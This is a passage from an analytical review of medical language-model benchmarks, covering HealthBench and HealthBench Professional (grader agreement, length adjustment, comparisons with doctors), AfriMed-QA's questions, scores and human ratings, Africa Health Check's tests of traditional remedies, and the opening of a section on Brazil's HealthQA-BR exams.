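Few of these weak spots are clearly knowledge gaps. A model that knows every cause of chest pain can still fail to ask how old the patient is, a habit that developers can change through training. When GPT-4.1 scores low on completeness, it may not have known the missing fact, or it may have known it and kept the reply short. An exam question on the same fact would help distinguish these cases, but HealthBench has no such paired questions.

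Global health is the largest theme and the most relevant to regional medicine. GPT-4.1's score of 39.8 could mean that it had too little knowledge of diseases and treatment outside rich countries, or that it had the knowledge but gave standard advice anyway, such as recommending a scan to someone whose clinic has no scanner. The criteria may also have been harder to meet than those in other themes, or may have reflected one physician's idea of what a poor clinic can offer. The theme score alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

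### How well the grader agrees with doctors

HealthBench depends on GPT-4.1 grading replies much as a doctor would. To check this, OpenAI had doctors grade a large set of replies themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the resulting data, in which 186 of the doctors made 60,896 judgements of whether a reply met a criterion. The judgements covered 29,511 pairs of a reply and a criterion, and usually two doctors judged each pair.

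OpenAI measured agreement with a statistic called macro F1. It starts from F1, which for the verdict "met" is

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of times the grader correctly said "met", FP the number of times it said "met" wrongly, and FN the number of times it missed a criterion that the reply had met. The same calculation for "not met" gives a second F1, and macro F1 is the average of the two.

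Simple percentage agreement would make a careless grader look better than it is. The doctors judged that replies met the criterion 77 percent of the time, so a grader that marked every reply "met" would agree with them in about 77 percent of cases. Its F1 would be 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro F1 would be only 0.44.

GPT-4.1's macro F1 as a grader was 0.709. Borgohain and Mariathas report that the doctors' agreement with one another on the same measure ranges from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme. So GPT-4.1 agrees with a doctor about as well as another doctor does. This is good evidence that the grader is usable, although it partly reflects how often doctors disagree, since they did not reach the same verdict in 22.5 percent of cases. Other areas of medicine have similar problems. In one well-known study, pathologists examining breast biopsies reached the reference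 diagnosis only about 75 percent of the time.

Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for the causes of the disagreement. Doctors disagreed most about context seeking, in 30.0 percent of cases. They disagreed on 28.0 percent of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, 13.4 percent where the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2 percent where there was no uncertainty. Better-written conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, because missing information explained only about 3 percent of the variation. Most of the variation was specific to particular combinations of reply and criterion. No doctor graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the remaining variation comes from doctors being inconsistent with themselves.

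The check is also limited because all 60,896 judgements are on the 34 consensus criteria, whereas an ordinary HealthBench score depends on tens of thousands of criteria, each specific to one conversation. Many of those may be easier to grade, since "tells him to note when the symptoms began" leaves less room for opinion than a general criterion about appropriate advice, but the agreement figure doesn't measure this. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a more direct check. Three senior Chinese physicians who had not helped to write the criteria graded replies to 159 test items, three for each of 53 conditions, without seeing one another's verdicts or the automatic grader's. The researchers compared each physician with the other two and required the grader to do about as well as the physicians did.

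Random grading errors largely cancel out over 5,000 conversations, but systematic errors don't, and scores can change with the choice of grader. When Inspect Evals reran HealthBench with the smaller GPT-4o mini as the grader, GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 16 to 22, GPT-4o stayed at 32, and o3 fell from 60 to about 50 on a sample of 250 conversations. A less discerning grader would produce this pattern, because it would give weak replies undeserved points and miss some that strong replies had earned.

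Scores on the subsets changed even more. On Hard, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 2 to 20.5. OpenAI had picked those conversations because models scored badly on them, and some of the low scores will have come from the original grader being strict. A new grader is strict in different places, so scores rise. On Consensus, the error rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 8 to 20 percent, even though doctors had validated those criteria most carefully. On the full benchmark, the order of o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed the same. Rankings with clear gaps therefore seem fairly robust, but comparing scores from two graders is unreliable.

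### Doctors' own answers

OpenAI also had physicians write replies to HealthBench conversations, and Inspect Evals reproduces the results. Physicians working without AI scored 13. Those who could start from replies by OpenAI's September 2024 models scored 31, better than the models alone. Physicians who could start from replies by the April 2025 models scored 48, while those models alone scored 49.

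A busy doctor's reply may be correct and still score low, because three sentences can meet only a few of eleven criteria. The doctors scored 13, below the 16 that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored on the full benchmark. Headlines said that AI had outperformed doctors, but few people would conclude from these scores that a practising doctor gives worse advice than a chatbot model from 2023.

OpenAI also noted that doctors don't normally answer medical questions in the style of a chatbot, The Decoder reports, so the comparison tests a form of writing that suits the models. The doctors' low score still shows that what doctors write in a reply differs from what doctors list when they set out everything a reply should contain.

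The April 2025 result is more interesting because the physicians started with the model's full-length reply, yet their edits did not raise the score. Perhaps the replies were already as good as the physicians could make them, or perhaps the physicians made changes that no criterion rewarded, such as cutting a paragraph that would worry the patient. Blind ratings of both versions by other doctors would help settle this.

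### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026, when it launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free version of its chatbot for verified doctors, pharmacists and some other health professionals in the United States. The benchmark has 525 conversations in which the user is a clinician. They cover consultations about patients, writing and documentation, and medical research.

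Unlike the original HealthBench, HealthBench Professional uses conversations written by doctors, The Decoder reports, and OpenAI included the hardest ones 3.5 times as often as it would have otherwise. About a third of the conversations came from red-teaming. A model's score is therefore much lower than its success rate on ordinary requests. Before the launch, doctors tried ChatGPT for Clinicians in 6,924 conversations from their daily work and rated 99.6 percent of the replies safe and accurate, according to OpenAI's Karan Singhal. The same product scored 59.0 on the benchmark. The benchmark score is lower because many of its cases are difficult and because a safe and accurate reply can still leave out much that a doctor would have wanted.

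OpenAI again compared its model with doctors, this time giving them unlimited time and access to the web.

| System, April 2026 | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

This comparison is fairer than the one in 2025. The physicians had time to be thorough, and clinicians write notes and answer colleagues' questions as part of their work. Choosing conversations that models find hard should, if anything, favour the doctors. But OpenAI designed the benchmark, its criteria reward a certain kind of thoroughness, and a 15-point lead is weak evidence of who would make the better decision with the patient in the room.

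GPT-5.4 scored 11 points higher inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, which can search and cite the medical literature. According to The Decoder, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the clinical setup and how much from the way OpenAI built the test. The other companies' models were tested without an equivalent product, and without ChatGPT for Clinicians, GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.7 by about one point.

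OpenAI's September system card has newer scores, but only for OpenAI's own models. The length penalty on HealthBench Professional is 1.47 points per 500 characters, about half the rate on the original HealthBench.

| Model | Raw score | Mean length in characters | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 | 3,818 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.8 | 3,389 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.4 | 3,618 | 57.7 |
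| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 | 3,228 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.2 | 3,185 | 64.7 |

The order is the same with and without the adjustment, and Astra's replies are the shortest of the five, so its lead over GPT-5.5 doesn't come from longer answers. The adjusted scores span 13 points, compared with 2.5 on the original HealthBench. OpenAI says that gains on HealthBench Professional have been a much better predictor of gains on its other, unpublished health tests, and now recommends it for tracking leading models. The recommendation is reasonable, although nobody outside OpenAI can check it against those tests.

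OpenAI first published wrong HealthBench figures for Astra because of a configuration mistake, and corrected them 19 days after the card came out. Outside researchers can catch such errors by running the same test, and *InclusionMed* now includes HealthBench Professional, with the length adjustment, among its benchmarks. HealthBench Professional scores should also be read with caution because an average over 525 conversations is much noisier than one over HealthBench's 5,000.

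### Expert opinion or graded evidence

Every score so far depends on what individual doctors thought a good reply should contain. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) criticise this reliance on expert opinion in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*. Medicine ranks evidence by how well it protects against error, and traditionally places expert opinion near the bottom, below randomised trials and the systematic reviews that combine them. A doctor may award points for a treatment out of habit, or because it is standard in one country. Mutisya and colleagues argue that HealthBench risks turning such regional biases and personal quirks into a scoring standard, and that an automatic grader may add its own biases.

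They expect the problem to be worst in low- and middle-income countries. They write that HealthBench has little coverage of neglected tropical diseases and that its criteria may conflict with regional guidelines. A wrong criterion produces a misleading score. If developers also use the rubric as a reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that earn more points, the model would learn the doctor's habit.

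They propose instead to tie criteria to clinical guidelines that include systematic reviews and ratings under GRADE, a widely used system for judging how certain the evidence is and how strong a recommendation should be. Each criterion would link to a particular version of a guideline, so that when a health ministry changed its first-choice antibiotic, the maintainers could find every criterion that had gone out of date. Criteria with stronger evidence would carry more points. An override would apply where local circumstances make the standard recommendation wrong, for instance where a clinic can't obtain the drug. They would also add feedback from patients' later outcomes.

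HealthBench answers part of the objection by having more than one physician validate its 34 consensus criteria, which makes them less likely to reflect a single doctor's quirks. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Fierce Healthcare that grading replies against physician-written criteria is "a very good way" to run such evaluations. Borgohain and Mariathas found that which doctor did the grading explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts, and that removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. But those doctors were applying criteria, not writing them, so the result doesn't show whether the criteria themselves were idiosyncratic. The analysis also didn't compare doctors by country.

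A stronger reply is that guidelines don't cover much of what HealthBench grades. No trial has established which question a chatbot should ask first when a worried parent gives too little detail, or how to explain a diagnosis to someone who left school at twelve. Doctors' judgement is the best available standard for these, and for some treatment questions as well. HIT Consultant (2026), reporting on an OpenEvidence product that rates studies automatically using a version of GRADE, says that the vast majority of clinical questions lack official guidelines. The claim helps sell the product, so the exact proportion is open to doubt, but doctors do face this problem when a patient has several diseases at once. Guidelines also contain expert opinion where trials are missing, and linking a criterion to a guideline requires deciding which country's guideline applies.

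The reply works for criteria about communication and for questions without good evidence. It works much less well for criteria about treatment, where guidelines often exist and the doctor may be remembering an outdated version or one from a different country than the patient's. For those criteria, Mutisya and colleagues are right that linking to the guideline would be an improvement, and it would be cheap compared with recruiting 262 physicians. It would also let readers check a criterion they disagree with. At present they cannot tell whether it came from a trial, a national guideline or the habits of the doctor who wrote it.

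## Questions from African medical schools: AfriMed-QA

GPT-4.1's low score on HealthBench's global health theme can't show whether the model lacked knowledge of medicine outside rich countries. AfriMed-QA tests this knowledge more directly, with 15,275 English questions from clinicians, medical trainees and members of the public, most of them in Africa. Olatunji and colleagues built it partly because African health systems have long kept their records on paper, so little of their material appears in the text developers use to train models.

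### How the researchers collected the questions

The researchers adapted a website that the company Intron Health had built to record clinicians speaking English and other languages in African accents. They recruited people through its existing users, medical associations and social media, and paid them $5 to $100 an hour depending on the task. The 621 contributors came from more than 60 medical schools and 32 specialties. Each could supply at most 300 questions and answers.

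| Type of question | From experts | From other contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice | 3,910 | 129 |
| Short-answer | 359 | 877 |
| Consumer query | none | 10,000 |

The experts were professors at medical schools in Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Malawi and South Africa. Clinicians who wrote exam-style questions had to use only African sources, which ruled out American exam-preparation books, and had to explain each correct answer. The experts provided answers but no explanations for their multiple-choice questions. A team of clinicians checked contributors' work against standard reference books and admitted only those whose work received at least 80 percent positive ratings.

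For the consumer queries, contributors saw a short scenario based on one of 472 conditions, symptoms and complaints common in African communities, then wrote one question about it as if to their local doctor. Mercy Asiedu (2025), a senior author on the AfriMed-QA paper, writes in a Google Research blog post that the scenarios were meant to keep people from disclosing their own illnesses and to make the questions less repetitive.

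The benchmark's coverage of Africa is narrower than its 16 countries suggest. Three of the 16 are the Philippines, the United States and Australia, which supplied 369 questions. Nigeria supplied half of all the questions, and Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Ghana together supplied 92 percent. No questions came from a French-speaking country. Ghana and Nigeria supplied three-quarters of the expert multiple-choice questions, which produce the headline scores.

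### One question of each type

The paper's sample multiple-choice question describes a 29-year-old woman with HIV who has had six months of worsening weakness and muscle pain. She has fallen several times, ibuprofen and paracetamol haven't helped, her arm and leg muscles have wasted, and a blood test shows muscle damage. The options are myopathy, polymyositis, dermatomyositis and a disorder of the junction between nerve and muscle. The answer is polymyositis, an inflammation of the muscles that HIV makes more likely. The case would fit an American exam almost unchanged. The question is flawed because "myopathy" means any muscle disease and so is also true of this patient, which leaves a candidate to guess that the examiner wants the more specific term.

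The sample short-answer question is about what a pathologist would see under the microscope in African cases of endemic angioedema, a swelling of the skin and mucous membranes. The reference answer lists fluid in the skin, widened blood vessels and eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. Textbooks describe much the same findings for angioedema anywhere.

In the sample consumer query, a contributor's roommate has stomach pain and bloating and thinks he has a peptic ulcer. The contributor asks which foods and drinks to avoid, and the human answer lists spicy food, citrus fruit and tomatoes. This is common advice, but it leaves out the causes of most ulcers, which are the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* and painkillers such as ibuprofen.

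### What 30 models scored

Olatunji and colleagues tested 30 models, none released after 2024. Accuracy on the expert multiple-choice questions ranged from 17 percent for Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, to 79 percent for GPT-4o. They also tested 29 of the models on MedQA. The table shows ten of those 29, with differences in percentage points.

| Model | MedQA | AfriMed-QA, expert questions | Difference |
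|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1 | 79.3 | −8.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.3 | 77.7 | −5.6 |
| Llama 3 405B | 80.7 | 76.3 | −4.4 |
| Gemini Ultra | 78.8 | 73.9 | −4.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.1 | 73.8 | −4.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 62.1 | 64.5 | +2.4 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 58.6 | 66.6 | +8.0 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 57.7 | 60.4 | +2.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.5 | 56.3 | −1.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.8 | 17.3 | −15.5 |

The drop in scores from MedQA to AfriMed-QA is clear only for the strongest models. All seven models that scored above 75 percent on MedQA did worse on AfriMed-QA, by 5.1 points on average. Across all 29 models the median drop was 1.6 points, and eight models did better on AfriMed-QA. For a model that gets about 60 percent right, a difference of up to three points between the two tests could easily be chance.

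The largest drop, for Gemma 2 2B, probably has little to do with medicine. An earlier version of the dataset had 3,000 multiple-choice questions, nine in ten with five options, so blind guessing would earn about 21 percent, which is more than Gemma scored. A model can do worse than guessing if its replies don't give answers in a form the scoring program recognizes, and the researchers report that this was a common problem. Claude 3 Opus, for example, tended to begin with a phrase such as "The most appropriate" instead of naming an option. For the same reason, most models scored lower when the prompt asked them to explain their answers.

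Larger models generally did better. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, mostly scored between 40 and 60 percent, and those with 11 to 70 billion between 60 and 75. Olatunji and colleagues note that this is a disadvantage for clinics that would prefer to run a small model on their own equipment. The paper's sizes for commercial models are unreliable, though, because companies rarely publish them. It lists GPT-4o, the best model, at only 12 billion. Comparisons are more reliable among open models from one family, such as Llama 3, where the 8-billion-parameter version scored 47 percent and the 70-billion version 74.

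### Why the medical models did badly

Models trained further on medical text mostly scored below general models of the same size. OpenBioLLM 70B, a medical version of Llama 3 70B, scored 66.6 percent, against 73.8 for the original. BioMistral 7B scored 44 percent, against 48 to 51 for the general Mistral models. The researchers suggest, among other explanations, that medical training fits a model too closely to its training data, making it less able to answer African questions.

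The MedQA scores are evidence against this explanation. A model overfitted to familiar exams should do well on MedQA, but OpenBioLLM 70B scored 58.6 percent, nearly 20 points below Llama 3 70B. Its developers had reported 78.2 percent on the same test, a figure repeated in Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). A discrepancy this large most likely comes from how Olatunji and colleagues ran the model or read its answers. When they prompted models to act as an experienced African doctor, the scoring program failed to read 153 answers from OpenBioLLM 70B and 456 from the 8-billion-parameter OpenBioLLM, but only 8 from Llama 3 70B. These medical models may have known more than their scores show, and OpenBioLLM 70B's eight-point gain from MedQA to AfriMed-QA is probably an artefact too.

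### Do models lack African medical knowledge?

The most obvious explanation for GPT-4o's 8.9-point drop is that models know less about medicine in Africa than in America. Olatunji and colleagues favour this explanation because disease patterns, available drugs and the stage at which patients seek care all differ. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* is more cautious, saying that such differences probably explain part of the gap.

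Question format explains very little of the gap between AfriMed-QA and MedQA scores. Most AfriMed-QA questions have five options and MedQA questions have four, but the extra wrong option would lower the score of a model with GPT-4o's knowledge by less than one point.

Models did better on questions that mention African places than on the expert questions or on those that mention no African place. If models lack local knowledge, these questions should be the hardest, and Olatunji and colleagues call the result counter-intuitive. Part of the explanation may be that most of these questions came from trainees, whose questions may be easier. Another part may be that naming a place doesn't make the medicine local. One question asks which disease, common in Africa, comes from the parasite *Trypanosoma brucei* and spreads through tsetse fly bites. The answer, sleeping sickness, is in parasitology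 textbooks everywhere.

GPT-4o's accuracy varied by 17 points between countries, which could reflect gaps in local knowledge, but the mix of specialties also varied. Across the benchmark, models scored lower on surgery, pathology, paediatrics, infectious disease, and obstetrics and gynaecology than on fields such as kidney disease and rheumatology. The table shows the share of each country's expert set that comes from three of the harder fields.

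| Country | Expert questions | Share in obstetrics and gynaecology, paediatrics or pathology | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 562 | 40% | 87% |
| Malawi | 347 | 22% | 85% |
| Ghana | 1,495 | 23% | 82% |
| Nigeria | 1,452 | 58% | 73% |
| South Africa | 54 | 100% | 70% |

The 54 South African questions are all about paediatrics, and with so few, chance alone could move the score by 12 points either way. Nigeria has more than twice Ghana's share of questions in the three hard fields. Specialty can't explain all the differences between countries, because Kenya has the highest score despite its large share of obstetrics questions. Comparing countries within one specialty would be the quickest way to separate the effects of country and specialty. Nigeria and Ghana, for instance, have 286 and 149 paediatrics questions.

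Even the average that Olatunji and colleagues give for Nigeria, 48 percent across 12 models, is doubtful, because the 12 scores in their table average 56 percent. One of those scores, 26 percent for Llama 3 405B, is probably also wrong, because the model's overall result implies that it answered about 70 percent of the Nigerian questions correctly.

Clinicians' ratings offer a more direct test of whether missing African knowledge explains the drop in accuracy. Without knowing which model wrote each answer, they rated answers to multiple-choice questions and recorded whether the question required African expertise. They judged that at least some was required for about one in six of the rated answers, and for one in five of GPT-4o's. If missing African knowledge explained GPT-4o's whole drop, its accuracy on that fifth would have to be roughly 45 points lower than on the rest. But clinicians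 rated its answers to those questions as slightly more correct than its answers overall (4.76 against 4.72 out of 5), and as potentially harmful less often (0.8 percent against 1.2). Claude 3 Sonnet's correctness rating was slightly lower on those questions than overall (4.60 against 4.69).

These ratings are too generous to rule out a local knowledge gap. Clinicians gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a higher average rating for correctness than GPT-4, even though GPT-3.5 Turbo got only 56 percent of the expert questions right and GPT-4 got 76 percent. But even lenient raters would probably have noticed a deficit of 45 points, so missing African knowledge is unlikely to explain most of the drop.

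Olatunji and colleagues give too little weight to two other explanations. One is that the expert questions may be harder. GPT-4o scored 85.0 percent in the paper's test of whether explanations help, apparently on the earlier 3,000 questions, and 79.3 percent on the expert questions. That 5.7-point difference within AfriMed-QA is larger than most models' drop from MedQA. The paper doesn't report African medical students' scores on the same questions, which would show how hard they are for people.

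The other possibility is that some answers in the key are wrong. Wrong keys lower strong models' scores more than weak models' scores, because a weak model would often have missed the question anyway, and this matches the pattern in the scores. Clinicians also rated the human answers to multiple-choice questions slightly below GPT-4o's for correctness, and judged 2.7 percent of the human answers potentially harmful. If those human answers are the ones in the key, some of the key is questionable. An audit like the one by Gema and colleagues, which found MMLU's virology errors, would show whether the key contains errors, though it would be slower because the expert answers lack explanations.

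For anyone who wants to pursue this, a Stanford group has published question-by-question results on a multiple-choice version of the benchmark that Olatunji and colleagues created. It contains 114,839 responses to 6,910 questions. The group fits a Rasch model, a standard method in exam research, which estimates the chance of a correct answer as

p = σ(θ − z + c)

Here θ is the language model's ability, z is the question's difficulty, c adjusts for the test conditions, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The formula alone doesn't show why a question is difficult, but researchers could label the questions that depend on local practice and check whether they are harder than others from the same specialty and type of author. The Stanford group also classes the benchmark as not yet saturated.

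### Newer models and a 25-question test

The newer scores come mainly from Google's reports on MedGemma, its family of open medical models. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report*, Google trained the models on 1,003 AfriMed-QA questions and tested them on 25. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) adds results for the Gemini 3 models.

| Model | MedQA | AfriMed-QA, 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
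| DeepSeek R1 | 90.1 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.6 | 84 |
| o3 | 93.3 | 84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.3 | 88 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.1 | 76 |
| GPT-4o | 86.5 | 80 |

With 25 questions, each answer is worth four points. Gemini 3 Flash beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro by three questions, which is most likely noise. Gemini 3 Pro's six mistakes are more than chance would explain if its real accuracy on such questions were 95 percent. This is weak evidence that the gap persists, because two or three ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys would be enough to produce the same result. Averaging the scores of several models doesn't help, because they all answered the same 25 questions. It is therefore unknown whether current models still score lower on AfriMed-QA than on MedQA, but testing them on all 3,910 expert questions would cost little.

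MedGemma's scores need extra care because its training data included AfriMed-QA. Google also generated about 200,000 synthetic training questions by showing a large model five examples at a time from a mixture that included AfriMed-QA, so MedGemma saw many questions in a similar style. Google says it kept the test questions out of training. The larger MedGemma model, making several attempts at each question, scored 84 percent, against 72 percent for the general Gemma 3 model of the same size. In the later report, MedGemma also scored 72 percent with a single attempt. Training on African questions therefore produced no detectable improvement on this test.

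*MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) also includes AfriMed-QA in the training data for a family of open medical models, to add African context. The researchers removed training questions that overlapped with their own tests, but AfriMed-QA wasn't one of those tests, so anyone who evaluates the models on it would risk measuring memorization. Clinicians on their panel objected to a training-data instruction to avoid "outdated" treatments, because an older drug may be the right choice where the newer one is unavailable.

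Contamination is a smaller worry for GPT-4o and its predecessors. Olatunji and colleagues argue that the questions were new and weren't in the training data of any GPT model they tested, so the rise from 56 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 79 percent for GPT-4o reflects real progress. The dataset is now public, so the argument doesn't hold for later models.

### Why BERTScore can't rank free-text answers

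BERTScore, which Olatunji and colleagues used for short answers and consumer queries, relies on BERT, an older language model that converts each word into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning in context. The comparison with the human reference answer has three steps:

1. For each word in the reply, find the most similar word in the reference answer. The average of these similarities is the precision, P.
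2. For each word in the reference answer, find the most similar word in the reply. The average is the recall, R.
3. Combine the two as 2PR ÷ (P + R).

Two fluent answers about the same illness share much of their vocabulary and grammar, so their similarity score is high whether or not the advice is right. On the short-answer questions, nearly all models scored between 0.86 and 0.89, and these small differences don't match the models' medical ability. JSL MedLlama 8B scored highest, at 0.890, but got 57 percent of the expert multiple-choice questions right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 78 percent right but scored 0.857, about the same as Gemma 2 2B at 0.856. GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B also scored about the same, at 0.883 and 0.880, but clinicians rated GPT-4o's short answers 4.64 out of 5 for correctness and Llama's 4.27.

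The researchers also tried ROUGE-Lsum, which measures shared sequences of words, and QuestEval, which checks whether questions generated from one text can be answered from the other. Both gave a wider range of scores, and the researchers say QuestEval separates the best models from smaller ones. But a wider range is useful only if the ranking makes sense, and on QuestEval GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than GPT-4o (0.507 to 0.496) and Phi-3 Mini tied with GPT-4.

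All three measures also depend on the reference answer. A model that told the man with the suspected ulcer to get tested for *Helicobacter pylori* and stop taking ibuprofen would score lower than one that told him to avoid tomatoes. Olatunji and colleagues conclude that no automatic measure reliably measures whether a medical answer is correct and complete, and leave the free-text comparison to human judges.

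### What clinicians and the public preferred

In the human evaluation, 58 clinicians and 321 non-clinicians gave 37,435 ratings of answers to 3,000 randomly chosen questions. The raters didn't know whether an answer came from a model or a person. Clinicians judged correctness, possible harm, omissions and irrelevant or invented content on a scale from 1 to 5. Non-clinicians saw only consumer queries and judged whether the answers were relevant, helpful and suited to the African context, but not whether they were correct.

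On the short-answer questions, clinicians scored most models above the human answers for correctness. The human answers averaged 4.44, against 4.64 for GPT-4o, 4.68 for Claude 3 Sonnet and 4.75 for Mistral 7B. The clearest difference was in omissions, where a lower score is better. The human answers scored 1.53, and every model but one scored between 1.05 and 1.31. On multiple-choice questions, clinicians found omissions in 14 percent of human answers and 7 percent of GPT-4o's. For consumer queries, raters also preferred the models' answers, which they found fuller and more relevant than the clinicians' short replies.

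This shows that people value a complete answer, and that paid online contributors often don't write one. HealthBench's doctors scored low for much the same reason. The result doesn't show that models have better medical judgement than African clinicians. Small models with poor exam scores were rated extremely highly. For example, Mistral 7B had the highest correctness rating on short answers but got only 48 percent of the expert questions right. The raters also never saw what happened to a patient who followed the advice. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) later reported a similar blinded comparison with Kenyan clinicians.

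Members of the public gave the models low ratings for reflecting African circumstances, from 1.2 to 1.94 out of 5, with GPT-4o the highest. They rated the same answers around 4 or higher for relevance. Some queries don't call for anything local, and the paper gives no comparable figure for the human answers, so part of the low score may come from the questions. Still, these ratings are better evidence of a problem than the exam scores, because a model can know the facts about malaria in Ghana and still answer as if the patient lived elsewhere.

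### Traditional medicine: Africa Health Check

AfriMed-QA's exam questions mostly cover hospital medicine, but about 80 percent of Africans rely on herbal remedies for primary care, according to an estimate cited in *Africa Health Check*. In that paper, Nimo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether medical language models know these remedies and whether the models favour Western drugs over them.

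They searched the medical literature from 2020 to 2024 and collected more than 100 remedies from ten countries, recording each plant's botanical name, the part people use and the condition it treats. Bitter leaf, for example, is listed as a remedy for fever and malaria in Uganda. They kept a remedy only if it met World Health Organization guidelines and published studies had found it comparable to a standard drug in results and safety.

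Their multiple-choice questions describe a patient's age, country and condition, and ask which traditional plant is most appropriate. The four options are the right plant, a wrong plant, the right Western drug and a wrong drug. The five models tested were medical versions of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. When they saw only the options, four of them chose a plant about half the time, and OpenBioLLM 70B did so 79 percent of the time. With the full question, all five chose a plant at least 85 percent of the time. Since the full question asks for a plant, whether they chose the right plant is more informative than whether they chose a plant at all.

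| Model, with the full question | Chose the right plant | Chose the wrong plant | Right plant as a share of all plants chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 49.5% | 48.7% | 50% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 47.9% | 37.1% | 56% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 48.9% | 37.2% | 57% |
| UltraMedicalLLM 70B | 52.4% | 37.8% | 58% |

A model that knew nothing about the plants would pick the right one half the time. BioMistral did no better than that, and the others did only slightly better. This is much stronger evidence of a knowledge gap than AfriMed-QA's overall scores, because the models understood what kind of answer was wanted and still couldn't identify it. (The fifth model's published results are identical to OpenBioLLM 8B's in all four columns, probably because of a copying error.)

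In a third version, the researchers added misleading cultural remarks to the options. OpenBioLLM 70B then chose the right plant more often, 59.2 percent of the time. Nimo and colleagues read this as a sign that superficial cues influence the model. That is plausible, since most of the gain came from the model choosing Western drugs less often, and it got only a little better at choosing between the two plants.

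The second experiment uses a fill-in-the-blank task, in which the model completes a description of a patient with either a traditional remedy or a Western drug. Two measures summarise the results:

- **Cultural Bias Score (CBS)** is the share of cases in which the model gives the Western drug at least as high a probability as the traditional remedy. If the model had no preference, it would be around 0.5.
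- **Cultural Bias Attribution (CBA)** is the share of cases in which the cultural details in the prompt push the model at least as strongly towards the Western drug as towards the remedy. To calculate it, the researchers start from a prompt without those details, restore them in small steps, and add up how much each word changes the probability of each completion.

A high CBS with a low CBA suggests that the preference comes from training, while a high CBA suggests that it comes from the wording of the prompt. Without examples in the prompt, BioMistral had a CBS of about 0.73 and a CBA of about 0.55, and the two other models tested had a CBS of about 0.80. Adding a few worked examples lowered most models' CBS by 0.05 to 0.20. Assigning the model a specified role lowered BioMistral's CBS to about 0.63 but raised both measures for UltraMedicalLLM 8B. Nimo and colleagues conclude that much of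 the bias comes from training, and that prompts can reduce it or make it worse.

A high CBS isn't always a fault, however. Common drug names appear in far more text than plant names, so a model may assign them a higher probability for reasons unrelated to any bias against traditional medicine. For some conditions the Western drug is also the better advice. Malaria can kill a child within days, and artemisinin-based combinations are the standard treatment, so a model that favors them over bitter leaf gives the safer answer. Nimo and colleagues acknowledge that the two treatments may not be equivalent in every scenario. The measures would be more convincing if they covered only conditions where a wrong choice does little harm, such as minor skin complaints.

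The study also treats each country as having one medical culture, although its authors note that Yoruba and Hausa herbal practices differ within Nigeria. Its sources are all in English, and it tested no leading commercial model, so its finding that models chose between plants almost at random may not apply to the systems that people in Africa now use.

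## Brazilian exams and guidelines: HealthQA-BR and its successors

HealthQA-BR contains 5,632 questions from Brazilian licensing and residency exams. It differs from the American exams in language, health system and the professions tested, whereas AfriMed-QA differs in medical content but is also in English. In 2026, researchers followed HealthQA-BR with studies of a new exam for medical graduates and two tests of models' knowledge of the Brazilian government's treatment guidelines.

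### Where the questions come from

Brazil's public health service, the SUS, covers more than 200 million people. The Ministry of Health publishes guidelines on diagnosing and treating SUS patients, including doses and check-up intervals, and SUS managers must follow them (Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*). HealthQA-BR combines three exams.

| Exam | Who takes it | Questions |
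|---|---|---|
| Revalida | Doctors with foreign degrees who want to practise in Brazil | 1,777 |
| Enare, medical | Doctors applying for specialist training | 2,691 |
| Enare, multiprofessional | Nurses, pharmacists, social workers and others applying for residencies | 1,164 |

Inep, a federal education institute, runs Revalida. According to *Performance Comparison of Large Language Models on Brazil's Medical Revalidation Exam* (Bessa, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025), candidates answer 100 multiple-choice questions and usually five written ones, and those who pass take a clinical skills test. *Benchmarking open-source large language models on Portuguese Revalida multiple-choice questions* (Severino, Basei de Paula and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 15 to 20 percent of candidates pass. The pass mark was between 60 and 67 percent from 2020 to 2023.

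The number of Enare questions on each specialty has little to do with how often patients need it. The medical version has 89 questions on homeopathy, 25 on neurosurgery and 10 on anaesthesiology, and the other version has 70 on veterinary medicine. Homeopathy therefore counts more than three times as much as neurosurgery toward a model's overall accuracy on HealthQA-BR.

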